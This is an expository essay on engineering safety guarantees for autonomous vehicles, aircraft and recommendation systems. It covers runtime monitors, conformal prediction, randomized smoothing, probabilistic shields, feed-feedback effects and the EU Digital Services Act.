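An RSS monitor can check the gap to a car only if something has detected that car. Bloomfield and Rushby raise this objection to RSS and similar safety functions, which typically use the same list of surrounding objects as the planner. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the monitor will approve a path that hits her. Engineers can prove that such a monitor's calculations are correct, but this doesn't make the whole car safe.

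Experiments can hide the problem. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex monitor for a driving model that processes images and language. The simulator gives the monitor's fallback controller the exact positions of all other road users, information that no real car has.

The Uber crash in Tempe is a better test. The car kept changing its classification of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, which Bloomfield and Rushby attribute partly to how it combined cameras, radar and lidar, giving priority to one and then another. The software never correctly predicted her path, so a monitor that relied on its predictions would not have checked for a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

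One answer is to give the monitor a simpler task. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, reviewed four fatal crashes involving automated driving and found that in each one the system had failed to detect or had disregarded something in its path. To avoid hitting an object, a car doesn't need to know what it is. Lidar measures distance directly, so a geometric algorithm can find objects without a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. The researchers proved that theirs detects any obstacle of height y at distance x if

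y ≥ kx + c

where k and c depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and c is 0.1 metres. The algorithm then detects a half-metre-high obstacle at up to 40 metres. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from about 17.7 metres per second, or 64 km/h, so this becomes its maximum safe speed.

This guarantee about perception assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. The detector also can't read traffic lights. It can't distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block either, so the car may brake hard for harmless debris.

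Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers have to choose between monitors they can verify, which may intervene too crudely, and monitors that behave acceptably but depend on learned perception. They suggest three ways to make the choice easier.

Their first suggestion is diversity. The monitor could have its own sensors, or different perception software that draws a generous box around each object without identifying it. Good evidence suggests that combined systems are more reliable than their individual parts, but nobody can say by how much. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also rely on independent sensing systems when they argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data could support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby call multiplying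 the failure rates simplistic, because some scenes are hard for every system. They doubt that any test set had included a pedestrian thrown under a robotaxi's wheels, as happened in San Francisco in 2023. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds that a Simplex design doesn't establish independence by itself, since both channels may share sensors, power supplies or processors.

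Narrower operating conditions also help. Bloomfield and Rushby propose several verified monitors, each for one narrow set of conditions, which they call a micro-ODD, after "operational design domain". In slow traffic, a forward radar and emergency braking may be enough. On a motorway, cameras with conventional software could look further ahead and slow the vehicle gradually. The approach also requires a verified component to recognise which conditions apply. They think this task is simple enough to do without AI, or with AI that engineers can justifiably trust, but they don't demonstrate it. A designer can also remove the problem, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track.

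The third suggestion, defence in depth, comes from nuclear power. A reactor's ordinary control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions drift, and a verified shutdown system acts only if both fail. In a car, a learned safety system with its own perception could sit between the planner and a simple, verified emergency brake. If the planner alone would trigger the brake once every 100 hours, and the middle layer dealt with 99% of these cases in time, the brake would act once every 10,000 hours, which passengers might accept. The middle layer needs only modest reliability because safety still depends on the brake.

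No one has proved that such a brake covers enough of the danger. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, and emergency braking would not prevent all of them. Some engineers reply that the exact cause matters little in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. But a monitor would still have to choose correctly, and swerving safely requires knowing what is in the next lane.

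### Does a safe fallback always exist?

The Simplex theorem assumes that the fallback always has a safe action. Stopping is usually safe for a slow delivery robot, but a car that stops in a motorway lane depends on every approaching driver to react. With the RSS figures above, a car arriving at 30 metres per second needs 140.4 metres to stop behind a stationary one. If a bend limits the view to 100 metres, the stopped car is safe only if approaching drivers have slowed down for the bend.

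Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the fallback has to find the shoulder and check that it is clear, which again requires perception. The manoeuvre can also cause harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021), in *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, discuss monitors that detect when a car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. The car could then call a human supervisor or carry out a "minimal risk maneuver", which protects people but may end the journey. It might also break a minor rule to keep a more important one, for example by stopping in a no-parking zone, so someone has to rank the rules in advance. A remote supervisor can't be the only fallback, because a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 150 metres if the supervisor took five seconds to respond.

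A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in midair, so its fallback needs a landing site and enough energy to reach it. If the nearest site is eight minutes away, the monitor must divert the aircraft while it still has at least eight minutes of power, plus a margin for wind. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that most runtime filters for vehicles check for collisions and local manoeuvres, not whether the remaining budget is enough to complete a mission. Such a filter could approve every turn and still let the aircraft run out of power over a city.

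Some failures leave no safe action. If a single-engine aircraft loses its engine just after take-off, there may be no clear ground within gliding distance. Engineers can avoid some of these situations by choosing a different runway or route, but for the rest, they have to assume in the theorem that the engine keeps running.

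## What can be guaranteed with a stated probability?

A safety guarantee can be a proved limit on the probability of harm. Many teams settle for this because they can't get certainty. Engineers can't rule out an engine failure just after take-off, for example, but they can measure how often engines fail and include that rate in the guarantee. People can also label a thousand images and count how many pedestrians a detector misses, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. Some networks are too large to verify exactly. For these, *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical mode of the network verifier NNV that samples inputs instead of covering them all.

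### Three different claims

Suppose a detector is right on 99% of daytime images and 59% of night images, and one image in ten is taken at night. A guarantee that it is right 95% of the time on average would be true, but would give little assurance to someone crossing the road at night, when the detector is wrong on 41% of images.

A guarantee for each case would have to hold with 95% probability in every condition, including darkness. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) notes that methods which assume nothing about the data can't provide this without giving degenerate answers, such as "this could be anything". Engineers can partly achieve it by calibrating separately for day and night, if they have enough images of each.

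The bound has a separate confidence level because engineers calculate it from one sample of images, which may happen to be easy. The confidence level is the probability that a sample drawn in this way yields a true bound.

### Conformal prediction

Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers record the size of its error in 19 cases that they kept out of its training. If nothing sets a new case apart from those 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is the largest is 1 in 20. The new error therefore has a 95% probability of being no larger than the largest of the first 19. If that largest error was 3 metres and the network now estimates 40 metres, the engineers can report a distance of 37 to 43 metres.

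For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, engineers sort the errors and take the k-th smallest as the margin, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, the new error ranks k-th or lower among all n + 1 errors, so it is within the margin. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.05, the margin is the 951st smallest error.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents a general version, which scores how unusual each possible answer would be for the given input and returns every answer whose score is low enough. A classifier might return "pedestrian or cyclist". The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, but a bad network produces sets too large to be useful. A 99.9% guarantee also takes at least 999 cases, and guaranteeing an error rate of one in a billion would take about a billion,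 so conformal prediction does not avoid the problem shown by the mileage calculation.

The 95% is an average over calibration samples as well as new cases. With only 19 calibration cases, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) that all their errors fall in the lowest 90% of the error distribution, in which case the margin covers fewer than 90% of future cases. With 1,000, coverage will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of 95%. These figures assume independent cases. *Learn then Bet* (2026) points out that the weaker assumption behind the ranking argument doesn't generally ensure such confidence in the coverage from a single calibration sample.

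If a verifier samples random changes to an image, its guarantee covers a new change drawn at random in the same way. The guarantee doesn't rule out adversarial examples, because an attacker doesn't choose changes at random.

### Conformal risk control

Missing one pedestrian out of ten is less serious than missing all ten. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the method to any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of pedestrians in an image that a detector misses. Lowering the detector's threshold makes it report more objects, so this loss can only fall or stay the same. Engineers choose the highest threshold for which

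(n/(n + 1)) × measured risk + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where the measured risk is the average loss on n calibration images. The expected loss on the next image is then at most α.

To see why, suppose the engineers could also measure the loss on the next image, and chose the highest threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 images to at most α. The next image is equally likely to be any of these, so its expected loss at that threshold is at most α. They can't measure that loss, so the formula sets it to 1, the largest possible value. This can lower the threshold but never raise it, and lowering it never adds misses.

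Solving for the measured risk gives a limit of α − (1 − α)/n. With α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the measured risk may be at most 0.04905. A threshold with a measured risk of 0.0494 would fail, even though that risk is below 0.05. With n = 19, the measured risk must be zero, so the detector has to find every pedestrian in all 19 images. With fewer than 19 images, no threshold qualifies. The same rule can limit how many unwanted videos a recommendation system shows.

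Some harms don't fall steadily as a system becomes more cautious. A car that brakes more readily hits fewer obstacles, but other drivers run into it more often. For such cases, *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares a fixed list of settings and aims for a stricter target than α. The extra margin allows for the largest gap engineers should expect between measured and true risk at any setting on the list. The theorem also requires the most cautious setting to be safe enough, and a car that brakes all the time may not be.

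### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee for each image. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to every pixel of each copy, and has the network label them all. The most common label is the answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

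R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies that get the winning label from the rest. If 99% of the copies get that label, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, so the centre has to move that far before the label loses its majority.

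With σ = 0.5 and 99% of the votes, the radius is 1.16. The earlier attack on the stop-sign detector, which changed each of 150,528 pixel values by 1/255, has a size of 1.52, so this radius doesn't rule it out. A vote share of 99.9% would raise the radius to 1.55, which is enough to rule the attack out.

Nobody knows the exact vote share, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, engineers can be 99.9% confident that the radius is at least 1.9. This takes 100,000 runs of the network per image, or three million runs a second for a camera recording 30 images a second. But the method doesn't analyze the weights, so it works on networks far too large for exact verification. Cohen and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. For 49% of the test images, the smoothed network gave the correct label and no change smaller than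 0.5 could alter it.

### Probabilistic model checking

When engineers know how likely each event is, a probabilistic model checker can calculate the chance of failure. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) models an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The aircraft can be in any of five sideways positions and three headings, and the controller can command left, straight or right. Wind or a faulty actuator may interfere, so each command works with probability 0.9 and is replaced by each of the other two with probability 0.05.

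Suppose the aircraft is in the leftmost position, pointing straight ahead, and the controller commands a right turn. There is a 5% chance that the aircraft goes left instead and leaves the taxiway. If it turns right as intended, a second right turn would rotate it too far, and even the best next command carries a 5% risk of that. If it goes straight, it faces the same 5% risk of leaving the taxiway as before. The probability of failure within two steps is

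0.05 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0975

The checker does this for every state. If p(k, s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure within k steps from state s, then

p(k, s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × p(k − 1, s′)

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Once an aircraft has failed, its p is 1. The tool PRISM took at most about 1.5 seconds to check 30 steps of the researchers' models.

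The result is exact for the model, but the model's probabilities are assumptions. If strong wind doubled the chance of a wrong turn, the two-step risk would be 0.19.

### Conformal shields

A shield blocks actions that could lead to an unsafe state, but it needs to know the current state. Scarbro and colleagues used a neural network to estimate the state from camera images. They took 5,500 simulated images from a small wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft, and set aside 15% for calibration. Conformal prediction turned the network's single estimate into a set of states with a 95%, 99% or 99.5% chance of including the true one. Their shield permits a command only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set.

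If the set contains both the leftmost and rightmost positions, there may be no such command, and the aircraft gets stuck. In PRISM's calculations, the conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure compared with a shield that relied on the single estimate. With 95% coverage, it could also raise the probability of completing the run. With higher coverage, the sets were larger and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

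*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested the conformal shield in 200 simulated runs of up to 20 steps. At its safest setting, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, so only 2% finished. At the setting that completed the most runs, 25% finished and most of the others failed. Getting stuck is acceptable if the aircraft can stop and wait for a person, but an aircraft that gets stuck on most trips isn't much use.

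The theory is also weaker than the name "shield" suggests. Scarbro and colleagues proved a limit on the overall risk only for perfect perception. If every permitted action has a risk of at most λ and the aircraft never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1, this is 41% after five steps and 96% after 30. For learned perception, the safety guarantee remained an aim because the calibration images did not come from an aircraft under the shield's control.

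### Do future cases resemble the calibration cases?

The ranking argument assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) formally defines cases as exchangeable if shuffling them in any way leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one source satisfy this condition. Summer images followed by winter images don't, and neither do successive frames of a video. A thousand frames from half a minute of driving provide little more information than one case, so a margin calculated from them may not hold on the next road.

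Engineers can look for violations by counting misses in new cases. With a 95% guarantee, they should see around 50 in 1,000, and 90 would be strong evidence that something had changed. But someone has to establish the right answers for those cases, and passing the check doesn't show that next month's cases will be similar.

A system can also break exchangeability by its own actions. Suppose a taxiing aircraft's network misreads 2% of images near the centre line and 20% near the edge. If 10% of the calibration images come from near the edge, the average error rate is 3.8%. If a new controller keeps the aircraft near the edge half the time, the error rate rises to 11%, although neither the network nor the taxiway has changed.

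One repair is to reweight the calibration cases. Each case near the edge should count five times as much (0.5/0.1), and each case near the centre 0.56 times as much (0.5/0.9). This gives the correct 11%, but engineers have to know how the mix of cases will change.

An agent can calculate how likely its old and new policies are to choose each action, and *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of these two probabilities as the weight. The method caps the ratio and uses data from the old, safe policy to decide how high the cap can be. This avoids simply choosing the boldest policy that looks safe, which would favour policies whose risk the data happen to understate. As the cap rises, the agent moves from staying close to its old behaviour to following the new policy almost freely.

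This method provably keeps the expected loss within the user's limit, under certain stability conditions and as long as the environment doesn't change. Experiments covered medical questions and the design of biological molecules. Driving would be harder because the ratios between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one multiply over successive decisions. If an action is 1.2 times as likely under the new policy at each of 100 steps, the weight for the whole sequence is about 83 million, and a few drives recorded under the old policy would dominate the estimate.

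Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem differently, by estimating the network's error rates separately for each position. A new controller changes how often the aircraft is near the edge, but not how often the network misreads an image taken there. To allow for sampling error, they estimate a range for each rate. If the network misreads none of 100 images from one position, its true error rate there could still be as high as 3.6%. Their shield takes the aircraft's past readings into account and permits an action only if, for all error rates within these ranges, the action is acceptable with at least a chosen probability β.

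In their comparison, with each method at its safest setting, this shield completed 22% of runs and the conformal shield completed 2%, but 32% of this shield's runs failed. For the finite models they tested, the theorem guarantees, with a chosen confidence in the calibration data, that the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least β to the power H. At the highest β they tried, 0.95, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36%. The guarantee also assumes that the error rates at each position stay within the estimated ranges, and fog could easily push them outside those ranges.

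Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a different fix in 2021. Their method widens the margin after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. Over the long run, the share of misses approaches the target, regardless of the order of the cases. But the system has to be told the right answer after each prediction, and the misses can all fall within a short period.

### When engineers know a vehicle only from data

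The taxiing model assumed known probabilities for every movement, but many machines have no accurate model. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that derives guarantees from recorded behaviour and sorts those guarantees into three classes.

Statistical guarantees come from random samples. Suppose engineers check the conditions of a candidate barrier certificate at 3,000 randomly chosen states that they didn't use to construct the certificate. If the conditions hold at all of them, the engineers can be 95% confident that the conditions fail in less than 0.1% of states, by the same arithmetic as the mileage calculation. This doesn't limit the share of trips affected, because a vehicle might pass through the failing states on every trip.

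Other guarantees rely on a limit to how fast behaviour can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a car's stopping distance can't grow by more than 6 metres for each extra metre per second of speed. If the car stops in 62 metres in a test at 25 metres per second, it is certain to stop within 65 metres at any speed from 25 to 25.5, provided the limit of 6 is right. But the number of tests grows quickly with the number of state variables. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 12 variables would take a trillion tests.

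Knowing a system's structure can reduce the number of tests needed. If extra weight never shortens the stopping distance, one test with a full load covers every lighter load. Samari and colleagues note that research on systems with random behaviour is less developed than research on deterministic ones. This gap matters because wind, wear and other road users all introduce randomness.

### A probability as the target for robots and cars

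In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should prove that a robot or car's probability of failure is below a threshold θ, then keep lowering the threshold, rather than try to prove the machine safe in every situation. They consider such all-situation proofs infeasible for complex machines in open environments, and simulation alone too unreliable. The thresholds they cite include one failure per billion flight hours for aircraft and one per 10,000 items for robots that handle objects.

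One approach is to use formal methods to prove the system safe in as many situations as possible, and statistics to put an upper bound on the risk in the rest. Suppose a proof covers 99% of a car's trips and the target is at most one failure per million trips. The car may then fail on at most one in 10,000 of the remaining trips. About 30,000 of these without a failure would support that claim, whereas testing without the proof would take about three million trips of all kinds. But collecting 30,000 of the remaining trips through ordinary driving would still take about three million trips in total, so the saving depends on staging or simulating them.

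For the statistical part, He and colleagues show that it is enough if

measured failure rate + sampling error + vehicle error + environment error < θ

The vehicle error is how much the failure rate changes because the simulated vehicle differs from the real one, and the environment error is how much it changes because the simulated surroundings differ from the real ones. Simulating more trips reduces only the sampling error. A hazard missing from the simulator, such as a flooded road, adds the same amount to the environment error no matter how many trips developers simulate.

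He and colleagues acknowledge that the two modelling errors are hard to calculate, and suggest estimating them from real data and improving the simulator with generative AI. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because real data are scarcest for the rare events that matter most. They also say developers would have to repeat the proof after every software update. The formula is still useful because developers must state each error separately to use it, and a regulator could ask for the evidence behind each one.

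Another problem is that θ limits only the average risk. If one trip in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user and the car fails on one in 1,000 of those trips, the overall failure rate rises by only one per million trips. A regulator who wanted to protect wheelchair users would have to set a separate limit for them, and developers would need enough data on those trips to show that they met it.

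## What can be guaranteed about a recommendation system?

Recommendation systems choose the videos, posts or products that each person sees. One system may serve hundreds of millions of people, so even a tiny average rate of harm can mean many harmed users.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe the usual design. The system gives each candidate item a score, which predicts how likely the user is to click on it, watch it or buy it. In one common type of model, each user has a list of numbers p, each item has a list q, and the score is

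s = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₖqₖ

Suppose there are only two numbers, one for cooking and one for football. For a user with (0.9, 0.2), a cooking video with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.74 and a football video with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.27. Real models of this type typically use 20 to 100 numbers. A training algorithm fits the numbers to past behaviour, so nobody decides what they mean.

The system ranks items by score, filters out any that break a rule such as an age limit, and shows the top of the list. It then records what the user does and learns from it, so its own choices shape its training data. Users cannot click on items that the system never shows, and items at the top get extra clicks because of their position.

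### Why the harms are hard to specify

Unlike a crash, which has a time, a place and a victim, harm from recommendations usually affects many people a little, builds up slowly and depends on who is watching. A video about losing weight may help one viewer and set back another who is recovering from an eating disorder, so a list of forbidden videos can't separate the two cases.

The problem is often the series of videos a feed recommends rather than any single video. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), TikTok's feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, and endless videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites research showing that the feed often amplifies an interest within 200 recommendations, which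 the median user, at about 90 videos a day, watches in little more than two days. Any damage may take months to appear, and by then school, family and friends have influenced the person too.

### A limit on unwanted videos

One way around the problem is to count the videos users say they don't want. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) analysed a month of records from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with over 300 million daily users. They kept only the roughly 29% of sampled users who had clicked "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video. Further filtering left 7,601 users, who watched a median of 4,623 videos each.

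Even these users rarely reported videos. About 60% reported fewer than one video in 1,000, and only 4% reported one in 100 or more. The platform still showed about 8% of the users a video that they had already reported. A similar share reported a video only the second time they saw it. Watch time was no substitute for reports, because people watched similar proportions of reported and unreported videos.

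The researchers' method works with any existing recommender. It drops every video whose score is below a threshold λ and shows the best of the rest. Conformal risk control, the theorem behind the pedestrian-detector example, sets λ from held-out records so that

E[flagged videos in the list ÷ videos in the list] ≤ α

where E is the average over users and over the records that engineers might have used to set λ.

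Removing videos that score below a threshold can empty the list or raise the share of flagged videos. Suppose a ranker gives a score of 5 to a video the user would flag and 1 to three harmless ones. Any threshold that removes the first also removes the other three, so the only acceptable list is empty. If a list of 20 with one flagged video loses ten harmless ones, the flagged share rises from 5% to 10%. The theorem requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, so engineers may have to use as the loss the largest flagged share at the current threshold or any higher one.

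De Toni and colleagues therefore fill the gaps with videos that the user has already seen and didn't report. This carries a small risk, since users reported a video for the first time in about 0.11% of repeat viewings. In at least three-quarters of those cases, the user had skipped the video the first time, so the method reuses only videos that the user watched for more than a set share of their length.

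In tests on recorded data from 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with lists of 20, both removal and replacement kept the flagged share at or below the target, though removal often cut more than necessary. As the target became stricter, removal sharply reduced ranking quality, while replacement reduced it less. Both also lost some videos that users would have wanted. Eliminating flagged videos completely required removing or replacing the whole list.

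When the researchers reused old videos without checking whether the user had watched or skipped them, the share of flagged videos exceeded the target. Excluding skipped videos fixed this. But nobody saw the changed lists, so we don't know from this study how people would react to more repeats.

The theorem limits the average share of flagged videos, not the harm to any one person. With α at 1%, 990 of 1,000 users could see no flagged videos while the other ten see only flagged videos. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) states the same limitation for its own guarantee, which offers no "protection for every user".

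Flags are also a poor measure of harm. A teenager who watches one self-harm video after another without flagging any adds nothing to the loss. Of the sampled users, 71% flagged nothing that month, so any limit on flagged videos would have held for them whatever they watched.

### Other guarantees, from strongest to weakest

The strongest guarantees come from hard rules that ordinary code applies after the ranker. For example, no list for a user under 18 may contain a video marked "adult". A filter can enforce this rule by checking videos one at a time and copying only those without the mark into the final list. The invariant is that the list so far contains no marked video. This is true of an empty list, and each step preserves it, so the usual methods for verifying software can prove the rule for every list and every ranker, however often engineers retrain it.

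The proof assumes that the ages and marks are correct, and the marks often come from a learned classifier. Suppose the classifier catches 99% of self-harm videos and a user watches 90 videos a day. If one candidate video in 1,000 is about self-harm, the user will see an unmarked one about every three years. If the recommender has learned that this user watches such videos, and one candidate in ten is about self-harm, the user will see an unmarked one about every ten days. The videos the classifier misses are therefore shown mostly to the people the rule is meant to protect.

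Certified resistance to fake ratings is a narrower guarantee. A seller might create fake accounts whose ratings distort what everyone else sees. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) limits the effect by training many small recommenders on random samples of users and combining their recommendations by vote. An item keeps its place if its lead is too large for the votes affected by fake accounts to overturn. With 943 real users and samples of 200, one fake account appears in about 21% of samples. Five fake accounts would leave only about 30% of samples without any fake accounts. Samples of 50 would raise that to 76%, but each recommender would learn from less data.

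Under the theorem, at least r of a user's N recommendations survive, whatever ratings up to e fake accounts give. In the main experiments, the calculated values of r were correct for all users at once with 99.9% confidence. Voting had little effect on accuracy. On a set of film ratings, 33.3% of the recommended films were ones that users had rated in held-out data, compared with 33.1% for a single recommender. But the main experiments used 100,000 small recommenders for each data set. The theorem also doesn't restrict what replaces the recommendations that don't survive, so an attacker could insert one dangerous product into a list of ten without violating a guarantee that nine survive.

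Exposure constraints guarantee a group of items, such as posts from a minority viewpoint, a minimum level of visibility. Suppose a user always sees the first post in a list of two and sees the second 50% of the time. Post A has a relevance of 0.9, and minority post B has 0.6. If A always comes first, B's exposure, the probability that the user sees it, is 0.5. To raise it to 0.6, the system can put B first in one list out of five. Total relevance, weighted by exposure, then falls from 1.2 to 1.17.

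De Pasquale and colleagues explain how to use linear programming to find the best such mixture for long lists. The mixture satisfies the constraint only on average, so in the example, a user who opens ten lists has an 11% chance of never seeing B first. *FAIRGate* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which a validator checks exposure limits after the ranker produces a list.

### Is a new version at least as good as the old one?

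A platform can also refuse to release a new policy until past data show, with high confidence, that it will perform above a set level. Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, do this with recorded responses to the old policy. Like Prinster and colleagues, they weight each response by how many times as likely the new policy is to make that recommendation, up to a cap. With z for these weighted responses, the new policy's true average is, with confidence 1 − δ, at least

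mean(z) − √(2 ln(2/δ) × variance(z)/(n − 1)) − 7 z_max ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

Suppose the mean is 0.30, the variance is 0.2, the largest possible z is 2 and δ is 0.05. The lower bound is 0.286 with 10,000 records and 0.244 with 1,000. If the required level is 0.28, only the larger data set justifies a release.

In one experiment, documents stood in for users and 10,000 topic labels for items, and new policies had to reach 95% of the old policy's performance. Two methods without the check fell below that level in all 30 runs for each of three old policies, while the checked method never did. However, the checked method rarely recommended new items, which made up a fifth of the catalogue but only 1.1% of recommendations when the old policy was already good. The old policy had never shown these items, so there were no records of them and they added nothing to the lower bound. Spreading the change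 over five releases raised their share of recommendations to 2.4%, but two of the 30 runs then fell below the required level.

For ranked lists, such bounds may also depend on assumptions about how people click. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2024), in *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, simulated users who mostly clicked on irrelevant search results. A method whose guarantee assumed normal clicking got drastically worse as it collected more data. Their alternative removes the incentive to move an item far from its old position. Its worst losses were about 10%, 12% and 20% on three data sets, and tighter settings reduced them. But keeping the new ranking close to the old one also limits how much it can improve.

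Companies also test new versions on live users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes Spotify's release rule, which includes "non-inferiority" tests for evidence that a measure has not fallen by more than a set margin. A platform could include a measure of well-being, but the evidence would cover only that measure and the period of the test.

### Why feedback weakens these guarantees

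Apart from the hard rules, most of these guarantees cover one list or one release. Over months, a recommender changes what its users want, and their behaviour changes the recommender. De Pasquale and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1. Each recommendation r moves it a little:

new x = (1 − a)x + ar

The recommender shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With a = 0.1, two users who start at 0.51 and 0.49 reach 0.83 and 0.17 after ten recommendations, and 0.98 and 0.02 after 30. If one recommendation in five is random, the average recommendation for the first user is 0.9 instead of 1, which slows the drift and usually stops it short of the extreme. The model leaves out friends' influence and people's tendency to click on things that anger them.

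Feedback can undermine the methods above. A threshold for unwanted videos is based on how people behaved under the old recommender, and the new lists may change that behaviour. Users who dislike their recommendations may leave, which improves the average among those who stay. Small permitted losses can also add up. If each monthly release may be 5% worse than the last, performance could fall by 46% in a year without any release failing its test. Comparing each release with a fixed reference level would prevent this, but only for the chosen measure.

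Engineers deal with feedback in vehicles by using equations for the vehicle's motion to prove properties of the whole closed loop. Nobody has similarly accurate equations for how a thousand videos affect a person's mood or opinions. A proof based on the opinion model above, though mathematically valid, would therefore be weak evidence about real users.

### What experiments and audits have measured

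Field experiments can measure some of these effects directly. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned nearly 5,000 US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm made users 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation and immigration. It had no significant effect on which party people identified with or on hostility between the parties.

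Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change. The feed had led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them afterwards. A safety plan that relies on undoing a bad release may therefore not work, because restoring the old software may not restore users' old behaviour.

Experiments can also identify better designs. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankers on 9,386 social media users and reported less polarization without a loss of engagement. Such results are stronger evidence about people than any theorem in this area, but they are averages for particular rankers over a limited period.

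Auditors outside the companies usually create simulated accounts and record what the platform shows those accounts. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) covers 36,971 videos from France, Italy and Sweden. It also cites an earlier audit of TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, in which accounts registered to 13-year-olds encountered harmful content significantly more often than those of 18-year-olds. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to test user controls by cloning accounts. Two clones start with the same history, and the auditor uses a control such as "Not interested" on only one of them, so later differences between their feeds can show the control's effect.

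Audits can reveal a fault that a company missed or didn't disclose. Those that use simulated accounts can measure exposure to content, but not harms such as depression. Their results also go out of date when the platform changes its software.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to minors and to mental well-being. They must take reasonable measures to reduce those risks, but the Act doesn't require a proof or an exact definition of harm. They must also pay for a yearly independent audit and offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. De Toni and colleagues point out that the Act lets approved researchers obtain platform data, which could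 help them test methods like theirs on platforms other than Kuaishou.

The European Commission made three preliminary findings on these issues in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, which it said could push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a fine could reach 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

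In July the Commission made similar findings against Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations among the features at issue.

The November 6 finding concerns the recommender most directly. The European Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had broken the Act over the "rabbit hole effect" of its "For You" feed, and faulted the company's risk assessment and countermeasures. All three findings were preliminary, so the companies could still contest them before a final decision.

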